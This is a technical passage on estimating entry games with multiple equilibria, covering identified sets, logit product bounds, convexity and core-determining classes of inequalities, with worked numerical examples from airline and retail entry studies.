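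In their airline study, Ciliberto and Tamer use "the identified set" to mean the set of parameters that satisfy their bounds. With more than two firms, this is generally an outer set. Galichon and Henry make the same point when they write that such restrictions may not exhaust the model.

### The cost of finding every equilibrium

These sets are slow to compute for three reasons, and each has a different remedy. An analyst has to find all the equilibria at every simulated shock, check the inequalities for every event, and repeat both steps for every parameter value in the search.

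To check whether a pure profile is an equilibrium, the analyst compares each player's payoff with what that player would get from each alternative action. With K players and two actions each, this takes only K comparisons per profile. The computation becomes heavy because there are 2ᴷ profiles and the analyst has to go through them repeatedly.

Ciliberto and Tamer's airline game has six players, and so 64 profiles: American, Delta, United, Southwest, one combined medium-sized carrier and one combined low-cost carrier. With 100 draws for each of 2,742 markets, the computer must examine about 17.5 million profiles for each trial value of θ. They evaluated their objective at about a million parameter values, which at 100 draws would mean about 17.5 trillion profiles before any allowance for sampling error.

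The computational burden also affected which competitive effects the study could estimate and which markets it could use. Ciliberto and Tamer merged Northwest, Continental, America West and USAir into a single medium-sized carrier, partly because the number of profiles doubles with each additional player. Keeping the four separate would have raised the count from 64 to 512. Merging them is reasonable only if they behave alike, and to make that more plausible, Ciliberto and Tamer dropped every market with one of these carriers' hubs at either end.

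Ciliberto and Jäkel (2020), in *Superstar Exporters*, applied the same method to a larger problem. They asked whether Denmark's biggest exporters in an industry keep each other out of foreign markets, and found strong negative effects of competition. Their data cover about 9,000 combinations of industry and destination country, each with up to seven potential entrants and therefore up to 128 profiles. With 100 draws per market, each trial value of θ involves about 30 million profiles. Markets with seven potential entrants are a tenth of the sample but account for about two fifths of those profiles. Koh cites this study, published in 2021, as an example of the computational burden and notes that its implementation took about a week.

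*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows that counting the Nash equilibria of a game is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It also shows that deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve many problems that have no known fast method. Both results hold even for symmetric two-player games. They are sometimes cited as proof that listing equilibria is hopeless, but listing equilibria is a different task from counting them or deciding whether there is more than one.

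Their proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a two-player game that has one equilibrium for each way of making the formula true, plus one more. Counting the equilibria would therefore give the number of solutions of the formula. In each equilibrium that corresponds to a solution, both players randomise evenly over n actions, one for each variable.

The hardness comes from finding these equilibria, which are mixed. The pure equilibria of a two-player game with m actions each are easy to list by checking each of the m² profiles, as Conitzer and Sandholm observe for games with few players. In their construction with two or more variables, this would find only the extra equilibrium, which is pure. An analyst who assumes pure play faces work proportional to the size of the payoff table, which doubles with every additional two-action player. Allowing mixed play can make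 even small games slow to solve, and Bajari and colleagues needed 20 minutes for some draws of a five-player game.

### The cost of checking every event

A game with n profiles has 2ⁿ − 2 events to check, leaving out the empty event and the one that contains everything. Since n itself grows exponentially with the number of players, the count rises very fast:

| Players with two actions each | Profiles | Events to check |
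|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 254 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,294 |

These figures apply to each value of the market characteristics. With six players, as in the airline game, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ events. Adding actions also increases the number of events rapidly. A game in which three fast-food chains can each open zero, one, or at least two outlets has 27 profiles and 134 million events.

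The proof of sufficiency also gives an algorithm that avoids checking the events one by one. A parameter value is in the identified set exactly when the delivery problem has a complete solution. That problem is a small linear program, specifically a maximum-flow problem, and standard software solves it quickly. Its size depends on the number of profiles and the number of different equilibrium sets that arise. The number of equilibrium sets is usually far smaller than the number of events.

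Galichon and Henry demonstrate this in an entry game with two types of firm and up to two entrants of each type. The game has nine possible outcomes, and therefore 510 events, but only 14 different sets of equilibria. On an ordinary laptop of the time, their program tested about 100,000 parameter values in less than a second. They also tried a more general method, which tested about 1,000 values per second. It finds the worst violation using the fact that L(A ∪ B) + L(A ∩ B) never exceeds L(A) + L(B). This property, called submodularity, lets a computer find the minimum of a function of sets without trying every set, much as convexity makes ordinary functions easier to minimize. Many of the inequalities also follow from others, so another remedy is to drop the redundant events from the list.

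The speeds in this example do not include a search for equilibria at simulated shocks, which would take nearly all the time in most applications. The program can skip that search because fixed costs are uniformly distributed, so the probability of each equilibrium set has a formula.

This also means that testing for the sharp set takes little extra computation. Ciliberto and Tamer's procedure already finds every equilibrium at each draw, but then keeps only two counts per profile. Recording how often each set of equilibria arises instead gives the analyst everything the flow problem requires. The test must allow for simulation error, however. Where the model predicts a profile's frequency exactly, as it does for (0,0) in the entry game, even a tiny error in the simulated probabilities leaves some need unmet, so requiring a perfect match would reject the true parameters.

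### The cost of searching over parameters

A conventional estimator looks for the single best parameter value, but computing an identified set requires finding every value that satisfies the inequalities, and the inequalities don't directly give the set's boundary. The obvious approach is to test every point on a grid, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Nine parameters with 10 trial values each give a billion combinations, which would take nearly three hours at Galichon and Henry's rate of 100,000 per second. With 20 trial values each, the same search would take about two months, even if finding the equilibria took no time.

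Simulation also rules out optimization methods that follow the objective's slope. With the draws held fixed, the counts stay constant while θ changes slightly and then jump when a draw moves from one equilibrium set to another, so the objective is flat almost everywhere. Ciliberto and Tamer instead used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse value to avoid getting stuck at a local minimum. They started it from at least five points for each specification, and from more than 20 for the simplest ones. After finding the lowest value, they kept searching nearby, usually for another day or two per specification, to map the region where the objective was almost as low.

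A search of this kind reports only the points it visited. If the set has a thin corner or a separate piece, the search may miss it and report too narrow a range for a parameter. An outer set has the opposite error, since its ranges can only be too wide. The difference matters when someone uses the range to argue that, say, competition has a substantial effect, because the missed values could contradict the claim.

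Koh's application to entry by Walmart and Kmart shows how much computation is still needed in a game with only two players and nine parameters. Koh first used a quick outer set to narrow the region, then searched inside it for points that satisfy all the event inequalities, after allowing for sampling error. The outer set took 112 seconds to compute. Collecting 10 million points that satisfy the inequalities took 3.9 hours of computing time, and the resulting ranges were still inner approximations.

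## Closed-form bounds from single action profiles

The single-profile bound, φ(y | x) ≤ L_θ(y | x), holds because firms cannot play a profile more often than it is an equilibrium. An analyst who uses only these bounds can avoid simulating equilibria and replace most of the search over parameters with standard optimisation.

Andrews, Berry and Jia (2004), in *Confidence Regions for Parameters in Discrete Games with Multiple Equilibria*, proposed estimating entry models from these inequalities, independently of Ciliberto and Tamer. They had in mind games where even listing the regions with several equilibria is hard, such as those between firms with many products. They simulated the probabilities on the right-hand side when no formula was available. Koh showed that, for a common choice of shock distribution, the right-hand side is a product of logit formulas and the resulting set is convex.

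### From an equilibrium to a product of logits

Suppose each player i picks an action a from a finite list. Write y₋ᵢ for the rivals' actions, and let the payoff be

Vᵢ(a, y₋ᵢ, x) + εᵢ(a),

where V is a known function of the parameters θ, and each action has its own payoff shock. The shocks are independent across players and actions and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, which has the cumulative distribution function exp(−e⁻ᶻ). The difference between two such shocks is standard logistic, so the two-firm entry game with logistic shocks is a special case.

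Now fix a profile y and ask when it is a pure equilibrium. The condition is that, for every player i and every alternative action a,

Vᵢ(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ, x) + εᵢ(yᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(a, y₋ᵢ, x) + εᵢ(a).

The rivals' actions y₋ᵢ are fixed numbers here, because they are part of the profile under test. Player i's condition therefore involves only player i's shocks, and whether it holds has no bearing on whether player j's condition holds. In the two-firm game, the shocks at which y is an equilibrium form a rectangle, with one side for each firm. Since the shocks are independent across players, the probability of the rectangle is the product of the probabilities of its sides:

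L_θ(y | x) = M₁ · M₂ · … · M_K, where Mᵢ is the probability that yᵢ is player i's best action against y₋ᵢ.

Each Mᵢ is the choice probability of a single decision-maker facing fixed circumstances, and with extreme value shocks it has the familiar logit form. To see why, write Vₐ for the payoff of action a before the shock and suppose that the shock to action yᵢ equals t. Action a is then worse with probability exp(−e^−(V_yᵢ − Vₐ + t)). Multiply these probabilities over all the alternatives and by the density of t, which is e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ), and substitute z = e⁻ᵗ. The integral becomes ∫ exp(−z · Σₐ e^(Vₐ − V_yᵢ)) dz from 0 to infinity, which equals 1 / Σₐ e^(Vₐ − V_yᵢ). Hence

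Mᵢ = exp(Vᵢ(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ, x)) / Σₐ exp(Vᵢ(a, y₋ᵢ, x)),

and θ satisfies the single-profile bounds if φ(y | x) is no greater than the product of these fractions, for every y and x. Checking this takes no simulated shocks and no search for equilibria.

Mᵢ is the probability that yᵢ would be firm i's best action if its rivals were certain to play y₋ᵢ, which can differ from the probability that firm i plays yᵢ. In the entry game with β = 0 and Δ = −2, M₁ for the profile (1,0) is 0.5, but firm 1 enters in 0.382 of markets when the firms choose between the two equilibria in the central cell by tossing a coin.

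In an example from a 2022 draft of Koh's paper, two retail chains each choose between no store, a discount store and a supercentre. A discount store earns 0.5 without a rival and a supercentre earns 0.1. Either format loses 0.3 if the rival opens a discount store and 0.5 if the rival opens a supercentre. If the rival has a discount store, the three payoffs are 0, 0.2 and −0.2, so a discount store is best with probability e^0.2 / (1 + e^0.2 + e^−0.2) = 0.402. Both chains opening discount stores is therefore an equilibrium with probability 0.402², or 0.161. In Koh's simulated data, generated by picking evenly among the equilibria, both chains open discount stores in 16% of markets.

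In Ciliberto and Tamer's airline game, the formula would replace the search for equilibria at every draw with 64 products of six factors in each market. It also has no simulation noise and changes smoothly with θ, so gradient-based optimisation methods can use it.

### The four inequalities of the entry game

In the two-firm game, F(−β) is the probability that a firm stays out when its rival does, and F(β + Δ) is the probability that it enters when its rival does. The four bounds, allowing the parameters to differ across firms, are:

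φ(0,0) ≤ F(−β₁) · F(−β₂)

φ(1,1) ≤ F(β₁ + Δ₁) · F(β₂ + Δ₂)

φ(1,0) ≤ F(β₁) · F(−β₂ − Δ₂)

φ(0,1) ≤ F(−β₁ − Δ₁) · F(β₂)

If the profits depend on market characteristics, β₁ and β₂ become functions of x, and there are four inequalities for each value of x.

We can solve these inequalities by hand with β = 0 for both firms and the frequencies from the running example (0.250, 0.014 and 0.368 for each one-firm profile). The first holds with equality. The third is 0.368 ≤ 0.5 · F(−Δ₂), so Δ₂ is at most −1.02. The fourth gives the same limit for Δ₁. The second requires F(Δ₁) · F(Δ₂) to be at least 0.014. Since F(Δ₂) is at most 0.264, F(Δ₁) must be at least 0.054, so Δ₁ is at least −2.87. Δ₁ therefore lies between −2.87 and −1.02, the same range as in the sharp set.

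Even together, the bounds are weaker than the sharp conditions. At Δ₁ = Δ₂ = −1.5, the bound on (1,1) is 0.033 and the bounds on the one-firm profiles are 0.409 each, so all four inequalities hold. But whenever both firms entering is an equilibrium, it is the only one. Both firms would therefore enter in 3.3 per cent of markets at these payoffs, but in the data both enter in only 1.4 per cent.

The sum of the bounds over all profiles shows how loose they are. It counts each shock once for every pure equilibrium at that shock, so it equals the expected number of pure equilibria. At Δ = −2 the sum is 0.250 + 0.014 + 0.440 + 0.440, or about 1.145 (the terms shown are rounded), and the excess over 1 is the probability of the central cell. Since the observed frequencies add up to 1, the bounds exceed them by a total of 0.145. If a game had exactly one equilibrium at every shock, there would be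 no gap, and the single-profile bounds would give the sharp set. These bounds should therefore work best where multiple equilibria are rare.

### Why the set is convex

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity helps with computation because a solver minimising a linear function over a convex set has found the best answer once no small step improves it.

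Suppose V is affine in θ, meaning linear apart from a constant, as it is in the entry game. Taking logarithms of the product formula gives

log L_θ(y | x) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ, x) − log Σₐ exp(Vᵢ(a, y₋ᵢ, x)) ].

The first term in the brackets is affine. The second is a log-sum-exp function, which is convex, so subtracting it leaves a concave function. L_θ(y | x) is therefore log-concave in θ, meaning that its logarithm is concave. The parameter values at which a concave function is at least some constant form a convex set, so each inequality log L_θ(y | x) ≥ log φ(y | x) defines a convex set, and the intersection of these sets is also convex. Profiles that never occur in the data impose no restriction.

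The projection interval of a parameter, the range it takes across the set, now comes from two convex programs that minimise and maximise the parameter subject to the inequalities. Nine parameters require 18 programs instead of a billion-point grid. In the 2022 draft, computing the intervals for the four parameters of the two-firm game took 2.9 seconds, with a characteristic that takes 1,000 values. Koh estimated that Ciliberto and Tamer's procedure would take about 440 days, by multiplying the time for one trial value, with 10,000 draws, by an assumed 100,000 trial values. No one would run the procedure that way, so the ratio of the two times means little, but most of the saving comes from avoiding the grid.

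The sharp set is generally not convex. In the running example with β = 0, it contains the pairs (Δ₁, Δ₂) = (−2.87, −1.02) and (−1.02, −2.87). Their midpoint, (−1.945, −1.945), satisfies the single-profile bounds but is not in the sharp set, because the share of markets where both firms enter would be 0.0157 instead of 0.0142.

For the same reason, adding information can destroy the convexity. Andrews and colleagues point out that in many entry models, whenever it is an equilibrium for no firm to enter, it is the only equilibrium, so the bound for the empty market should hold with equality. Imposing the equality gives a smaller set, but it adds the reverse inequality, that L_θ be no larger than the observed frequency, and the values that satisfy it need not form a convex set. An analyst can use the convex programs first, then test the remaining points against the stronger conditions.

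### Shocks with other distributions

Convexity does not require the extreme value shocks that the logit formula needs. It follows from Prékopa's theorem, which says that if a function of θ and ε is jointly log-concave, then integrating over ε leaves a log-concave function of θ.

To apply it, consider one player and one profile. The player's action is best when a list of inequalities holds, each affine in θ and ε together, so the pairs (θ, ε) that satisfy them form a convex set. The set's indicator function is log-concave, and so is its product with a log-concave density of ε. Integrating that product over ε gives Mᵢ, which is therefore log-concave in θ. A product of log-concave functions is log-concave, so L_θ is too.

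Normal, logistic and extreme value densities are log-concave. With two actions and independent normal shocks, each factor is a value of the normal distribution function, which any statistical package can calculate, so the analyst loses very little by choosing normal shocks. The argument fails for heavy-tailed distributions such as Student's t, which are not log-concave.

### A shock shared by the whole market

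Some towns are attractive to every retailer for reasons that are not in the data. This makes the firms' shocks positively correlated, and the product formula no longer applies directly. The usual remedy is to add a common shock λ, so that a firm that enters earns

β + Δ · (1 if the rival enters, 0 if not) + σλ + εᵢ,

where λ has a standard normal distribution and σ is its scale. Both firms know λ.

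For a given λ, the remaining shocks are independent, so the product formula holds with β + σλ in place of β. The single-profile bound is the average of that product over λ:

L_θ(y | x) = ∫ M₁(λ) · M₂(λ) · … · M_K(λ) · h(λ) dλ,

where h is the density of λ. The integral has a single dimension however many players there are. Koh replaces it with an average over 20 or 40 evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution.

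Sometimes the model can fit the data only if it includes a common shock. Suppose that (0,0) and (1,1) each occur in 0.4 of markets and each one-firm profile in 0.1. If σ = 0 and competition does not help either firm, the product of the upper bounds on (0,0) and (1,1) is at most F(−β₁)F(β₁) · F(−β₂)F(β₂), which is never more than 1/16. To fit the data, the product would have to be at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so no payoffs fit under these conditions. With β = Δ = 0, the model matches all four frequencies exactly at a σ of about 3.6.

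In this example, the identified set is also no longer convex once σ is an unknown parameter. Because λ is symmetric around zero, σ and −σ give identical predictions. Both 3.6 and −3.6 therefore fit the data, but their midpoint, σ = 0, does not. Requiring σ to be non-negative removes this case, but the convexity proof still fails because Prékopa's theorem requires payoffs that are affine in the parameters and shocks jointly, and σλ is the product of a parameter and a shock.

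If the analyst fixes σ, then σλ is affine in λ and the theorem applies again. The remaining parameters that satisfy the bounds at that σ form a convex slice of the whole set. Koh's procedure takes a list of values for σ and checks at each one whether any parameters satisfy the bounds. If some do, the convex programs give the projection intervals for that slice. The reported interval runs from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum across the slices. The procedure therefore still needs a grid search over σ, and a slice between two grid values could extend further than its neighbours.

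As σ grows, the total shock to a firm's profit has a larger variance, π²/3 + σ² with logistic εᵢ, so the same coefficient matters less. A rival effect of −2 is 1.10 standard deviations of the total shock when σ = 0 and only 0.50 when σ = 3.6. Koh divides every coefficient by this standard deviation before combining the slices. The theorem applies to the exact integral, and an average of a few log-concave functions need not be log-concave, so it is sensible to rerun some of the programs from different starting points and with more quantiles.

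### Choosing how many outlets to open

Chains often choose how many outlets to open as well as whether to enter. A single shock that raises the profitability of every outlet is more plausible than a separate extreme value shock for each number of outlets. With separate shocks, a town that is surprisingly good for two outlets would be no more likely to be good for one.

Aradillas-López and Rosen analysed games of this kind in *Inference in ordered response games with complete information* (2022). They assumed that each further outlet adds less to a chain's payoff than the one before, and that a higher shock makes expansion more attractive. Under these assumptions, a number of outlets is best if the chain would gain neither by closing one nor by opening one more, so the analyst doesn't need to find all the equilibria or put an upper limit on the number of outlets. They used the model to study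 how many stores Lowe's and Home Depot operate in local markets. They also characterised the sharp set, but because it can involve an overwhelming number of inequalities when there are many players or actions, they proposed outer sets that use only some of them.

Koh combines this structure with logistic shocks. Suppose chain i opens yᵢ outlets and earns

yᵢ · (β + Δ · yⱼ − η · yᵢ + εᵢ),

where yⱼ is the number of rival outlets and η, which is positive, measures how quickly the chain's own outlets crowd each other out. Going from k − 1 outlets to k changes the payoff by

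β + Δ · yⱼ − η(2k − 1) + εᵢ,

which is positive when εᵢ is above the threshold

e(k, yⱼ) = η(2k − 1) − Δ · yⱼ − β.

The thresholds rise with k because η is positive. If εᵢ lies between e(k, yⱼ) and e(k + 1, yⱼ), each outlet up to the kth adds to the payoff and every further one reduces it, so k is the best choice given yⱼ. With logistic shocks, the probability that εᵢ falls in this interval is F(e(k + 1, yⱼ)) − F(e(k, yⱼ)). The lower threshold is minus infinity for zero outlets, and the upper threshold is plus infinity for the largest permitted number.

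If β = 0, Δ = −0.5 and η = 0.5, and each chain can open at most two outlets, the thresholds are as follows.

| Rival's outlets | Opens none if the shock is | Opens one if the shock is | Opens two if the shock is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 1 | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 | above 2.0 |
| 2 | below 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | above 2.5 |

The probability that chain 1 opens one outlet when chain 2 opens none is F(1.5) − F(0.5) = 0.195, and the probability that chain 2 opens none when chain 1 opens one is F(1.0) = 0.731. The chains can therefore play (1,0) in at most 0.195 · 0.731 = 14.3% of markets. The bound for (1,1), where each chain opens one outlet, is (F(2) − F(1))² = 2.2%.

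The thresholds are affine in the parameters, so Prékopa's theorem applies and the set is convex for each value of σ, as it is in the logit case. If η were negative, the thresholds would be in the wrong order and the formula for one outlet would give a negative number. An analyst who expects economies of scale within a town, such as a shared warehouse, therefore can't use the formula.

A chain may also choose a whole set of products or locations. With ten yes-or-no decisions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the logit denominator has a term for each. Koh's alternative assumes a separate shock for each decision and checks only whether the chain could gain by changing any single decision. The probability of passing these checks is a product of ten logit terms. Every best response passes them, so the product is a valid upper bound. The bound can be loose because a chain might gain by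 adding two complementary products together even when adding either one alone would bring no gain.

### How much the bounds give up

In the 2022 draft, Koh compares the sharp set with the set from single-profile bounds in a two-firm game where β₁ = β₂ = 0 and Δ₁ = Δ₂ = −0.5. When the game has two equilibria, the firms play each half the time. The analyst observes the exact outcome frequencies but knows none of the four parameters. The interval for the effect of competition on each firm is −0.936 to −0.014 under the sharp set and −0.945 to −0.005 under the single-profile bounds, a small difference compared with the width of either interval.

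These intervals, like the −0.910 to −0.055 quoted earlier from the 2026 version, are numerical approximations and slightly too short. The exact interval is −0.951 to 0 for both sets, which agrees with the −0.95 to 0 that the draft gives for the sharp set in a separate calculation. The lower end is attained at β₁ = 0.195, β₂ = −0.216, Δ₁ = −0.951 and Δ₂ = 0. At those values firm 1's entry does not affect firm 2, so the game has only one equilibrium at every shock, and it reproduces all four frequencies. The four inequalities allow no lower value of Δ₁. Swapping the firms gives the upper end. The data are therefore consistent with competition having no effect on one of the firms, but not with it having no effect on either, since entry decisions would then be independent.

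The interval is wide mainly because the data provide only three free numbers, since the four frequencies add up to one, and the model has four unknown parameters. Three equations would not generally determine four unknowns even if there were never more than one equilibrium, so multiple equilibria have little to do with the width. An analyst who knew that the firms toss a coin would still get −0.951 to 0, because the games at both ends of the interval never have more than one equilibrium and the coin is never used. The example has no variation in market characteristics, which would add frequencies without adding as many parameters.

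The table shows how the exact interval for Δ₁ changes when the analyst knows more, using the same frequencies.

| Known in advance | Sharp set | Single-profile bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four parameters | −0.951 to 0 | −0.951 to 0 |
| β₁ = β₂ = 0 | −0.562 to −0.437 | −0.562 to −0.437 |
| β₁ = β₂ = 0 and Δ₁ = Δ₂ | −0.5 | −0.5 to −0.437 |

In the second row, two parameters are unknown and the interval is much shorter. Its remaining width comes from multiplicity, since knowing about the coin toss would now shrink it to the single point −0.5. The sharp and outer intervals agree in the first two rows, even though the outer set is larger, because its extra points lie inside the range that the sharp set already covers. In the last row, only one parameter is unknown, and the sharp set is a single point, while the single-profile bounds give an interval with the true value at one end.

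The example is also favourable to the single-profile bounds because weak competition rarely produces two equilibria. The central cell has probability 0.015 at Δ = −0.5 and 0.145 at Δ = −2. At Δ = −2, an analyst who knows that β = 0 and that the two effects are equal can recover Δ exactly from the sharp set, but the single-profile bounds only narrow it to between −2 and −1.02. The bounds also fail to rule out the impossible frequencies in the earlier three-firm example.

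Koh's simulation of the outlet game tests the bounds on richer data. Two chains choose up to two outlets each, and a characteristic of each chain takes two values, so there are four kinds of market with nine profiles each. That gives 32 free frequencies for four unknown parameters, with σ treated as known. The true effect of a rival's outlet is −0.5, and the single-profile bounds put it between −0.501 and −0.462. The calculation took 2.7 seconds. The intervals for all four parameters are less than 0.05 wide, but the simulation does not include the sharp set, so it is unclear how much the other events would narrow them.

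### When the bounds can reject the true payoffs

An outer set, however loose, contains the true payoffs when the assumptions are correct, but it can exclude them when an assumption fails. The most important assumption is that firms play pure equilibria. If β = 0, Δ = −2 and the firms always play the mixed equilibrium in the central cell, firm 1 enters there with probability ε₂/2 and firm 2 with probability ε₁/2. Averaged over the cell, this adds 0.027 to the frequency with which both enter, bringing it to 0.041. The single-profile upper bound at the true payoffs is 0.014, so the analyst would reject those payoffs.

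The bounds also assume that the firms' shocks are independent apart from any common shock. If Δ = −2 and the two firms always had the same shock, both entering would be an equilibrium with probability 0.119, but the product formula gives 0.014. An analyst who ignored a strong positive correlation could therefore reject the true effect of competition and conclude that it is weaker than it is. A common shock with the same scale for every firm accounts for towns that are good for all firms, but not for two chains that compete for the same sites or a shock that helps one firm at the expense of another.

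Andrews and colleagues mention weaker conditions that use only one firm's choices, and suggest them when rivals' profits are hard to model. If (0,1) occurs, staying out must be best for firm 1 when firm 2 enters, so φ(0,1) ≤ F(−β₁ − Δ₁). This inequality involves only firm 1's shock, so it holds however the shocks are correlated, but the resulting bounds are much wider. In the running example with β = 0, the single-firm conditions for (0,1) and (1,1) put Δ₁ between −4.24 and 0.54, so the analyst can't tell whether competition hurts firm 1.

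The product formula holds for any payoff function, but convexity requires payoffs that are affine in the parameters. Models that derive profits from an explicit theory of demand and pricing usually don't have such payoffs. The bounds are still easy to evaluate in those models, but a solver may stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one, which would make the reported interval too short. The set is also an outer set, so if the model is misspecified, it can be non-empty and misleadingly narrow even when the sharp set is empty.

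When every player has two actions, similar products also give the probabilities of events that contain more than one profile, so an analyst can recover what the single-profile bounds leave out.

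## The exact identified set in games with two actions per player

The single-profile bounds leave out every event that contains more than one profile, such as "exactly one firm enters". When each player has two actions, those events also have formulas, so an analyst can calculate the sharp set without simulating shocks. Koh showed this in the 2022 draft. The 2026 revision focuses on single profiles, which keep the problem convex, and then looks for the sharp set by testing points inside the outer set.

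### Boxes and their intersections

Suppose firm i earns Vᵢ(y₋ᵢ) + εᵢ from entering and 0 from staying out, where y₋ᵢ denotes the rivals' actions. It enters when its shock is at least the threshold −Vᵢ(y₋ᵢ). A profile is an equilibrium when every entrant's shock is above its threshold and every other firm's shock is below. Each shock must therefore lie in an interval, so the shocks that support the profile form a box, like the rectangles in the two-firm game.

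Several profiles are equilibria at once where their boxes overlap, and an overlap of boxes is itself a box. For a set B of profiles, the side for firm i runs from ℓᵢ, the highest threshold among the profiles in which i enters, to uᵢ, the lowest threshold among those in which it stays out. If i never enters in B, then ℓᵢ is minus infinity, and if it always enters, uᵢ is plus infinity. With independent logistic shocks, the probability of the overlap is a product of differences:

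R(B) = ∏ᵢ max(0, F(uᵢ) − F(ℓᵢ)).

In the running example, with β = 0 and Δ = −2, (1,0) needs ε₁ above 0 and ε₂ below 2, while (0,1) needs the reverse. Both are equilibria when both shocks lie between 0 and 2, which has probability 0.381² = 0.145. Adding the two single probabilities counts this central cell twice, so we subtract it once:

L({(0,1), (1,0)}) = 0.440 + 0.440 − 0.145 = 0.736 (from unrounded values).

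The same principle, inclusion–exclusion, applies to larger events. We add R for each profile in the event, subtract it for each pair, add it for each triple, and so on. A shock that supports three of the profiles is counted three times in the first sum, three times in the second and once in the third, so its net count is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

In the earlier three-firm game, where each firm earns 2 + ε alone and loses 2 for each rival that enters, all three one-firm profiles can be equilibria at once. Each profile is an equilibrium with probability 0.2202, any given two both are with probability 0.0725, and all three are with probability 0.0552. The event "exactly one firm enters" therefore has a generalised likelihood of 3 · 0.2202 − 3 · 0.0725 + 0.0552 = 0.498.

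The construction requires each player's shock to be a single number, which is always the case with two actions. It also covers the outlet game, where one shock raises the value of every outlet. At the earlier payoffs, the profiles (1,0) and (0,1) are each an equilibrium with probability 0.143. Both are equilibria when both shocks lie between 0.5 and 1, which has probability 0.012, so at least one is an equilibrium with probability 0.273. If the shocks are correlated normal variables, the regions are still boxes, but the product formula no longer gives their probabilities, so computing them requires a numerical routine for the multivariate normal distribution.

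### What the extra event rules out

Suppose β = 0 and Δ = −1.5 for both firms. As the previous section showed, the running data satisfy all four single-profile bounds at these values. But the event "exactly one firm enters" has a generalised likelihood of 0.409 + 0.409 − 0.101 = 0.717, which is below its frequency of 0.736 in the data, so no selection rule can make these values fit.

If the two firms' effects can differ, the event's generalised likelihood is 1 − 0.250 − F(Δ₁) · F(Δ₂), because the one-firm profiles cover every shock that supports neither (0,0) nor (1,1). The inequality then requires F(Δ₁) · F(Δ₂) to be at most 0.0142, and the bound on (1,1) requires it to be at least 0.0142, so the sharp set is a curve from (−2.87, −1.02) to (−1.02, −2.87). The single-profile bounds alone give a region with this curve as one edge and (−1.02, −1.02) as the opposite corner.

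The two sets have the same projection intervals but differ in which pairs of effects they allow. Every point on the curve has at least one effect of −2 or stronger, since the product of the two probabilities equals F(−2)². The outer set also allows both effects to be about half that strong.

With the extra event, the sharp set may no longer be convex because, as Koh notes, a union of convex regions need not be convex. A solver that minimises Δ₁ over the sharp set can therefore stop too early and report too short an interval.

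The convex programs provide a check on the solver's interval. Their interval always contains the sharp one, and the solver's lies inside the sharp one, so each true endpoint is between the two computed endpoints. When the computed intervals agree, as they do for Δ₁ here, they are exact. Otherwise, running the solver from more starting points may narrow the gap.

### Which events can be dropped

The two-firm game has 14 events, but most of their inequalities are redundant. For example, "at most one firm enters" combines "no firm enters" and "exactly one firm enters". No shock supports both (0,0) and a one-firm profile, so the generalised likelihood of the combined event is the sum of those of its parts, 0.250 + 0.736 = 0.986. Adding the inequalities for the parts therefore gives the inequality for the combined event.

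In general, an event is redundant if it splits into two groups of profiles and no shock supports a profile from each. It is enough to check pairs of profiles, one from each group. In the two-firm game with competition, this rule leaves five events: the four single profiles and "exactly one firm enters". Economists call a collection of events whose inequalities imply all the others a core-determining class.

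The splitting rule does not always give the shortest list. Suppose three firms benefit from each other's presence, and only the number of rivals matters. Each shock then supports at most two equilibria. The only pairs of profiles that can be equilibria at the same shock are the empty market with any two-firm profile, the empty market with the full market, and the full market with any one-firm profile. The splitting rule keeps 85 of the 254 events.

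Luo, Ponomarev and Wang (2025), in *Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions*, add that an event is also redundant when the profiles outside it split into groups that are never equilibria at the same shock. One example is the event "nobody or everybody enters". One or two firms enter in the other six profiles, and no two of those profiles are equilibria at the same shock. Each must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium. Adding these six lower bounds gives a lower bound on how often one or two firms enter, and therefore an upper bound on how often nobody or everybody does. The event's own inequality gives the same upper bound, so it is redundant.

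With this condition, only 14 events remain. Twelve are the upper and lower bounds that Ciliberto and Tamer would use for the one-firm and two-firm profiles. The other two are "nobody or exactly two firms enter" and "everybody or exactly one firm enters". In this game, then, their bounds fall just two inequalities short of the sharp set. Luo and colleagues prove that no shorter list is enough, and count the inequalities for larger games:

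| Firms | All events | Shortest list if firms compete | Shortest list if firms benefit from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 254 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,534 | 94 | 23,770 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 2,109 | No result within a minute |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 1.1 million | No result within a minute |

The entry of 4 for two competing firms is consistent with the five events above. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, write the model's predictions for this game as four restrictions, with one equality each for (0,0) and (1,1) and a lower and an upper limit for (1,0). Expressing the same predictions using only upper bounds requires five of them. Swapping the labels of firm 2's two actions turns the game with mutual benefits into the competitive one, so its entry of 5 reflects only a different way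 of counting.

In the competitive column, if only the number of rivals matters to each firm, all equilibria at a given shock have the same number of entrants, so any event that mixes different numbers splits into one part for each number. With four firms, the profiles form groups of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Each non-empty subset of a group contributes one upper bound, for a total of 1 + 15 + 63 + 15 + 1 = 95, one more than in the table. When it matters which rival enters, as in Ciliberto and Tamer's airline game, equilibria with different numbers of entrants can occur at the same shock, and the groups merge.

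The shortest list depends only on which sets of equilibria can occur, not on their probabilities. If all the effects are negative in a game of this kind, the same list works for every parameter value and every market, so the analyst computes it only once. If the signs are unknown, each firm's effect may be negative, zero or positive, so three firms need up to 27 lists. If it matters which rival enters, the order of a firm's thresholds may also change with the parameters, which can require more lists.

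### Counting the work

Dropping events does not shorten the formulas for the remaining ones. An event with m profiles needs up to 2ᵐ − 1 terms. "Exactly one of three firms enters" contains three profiles and has seven terms, while "exactly three of six firms enter" contains 20 profiles and has 1,048,575 terms.

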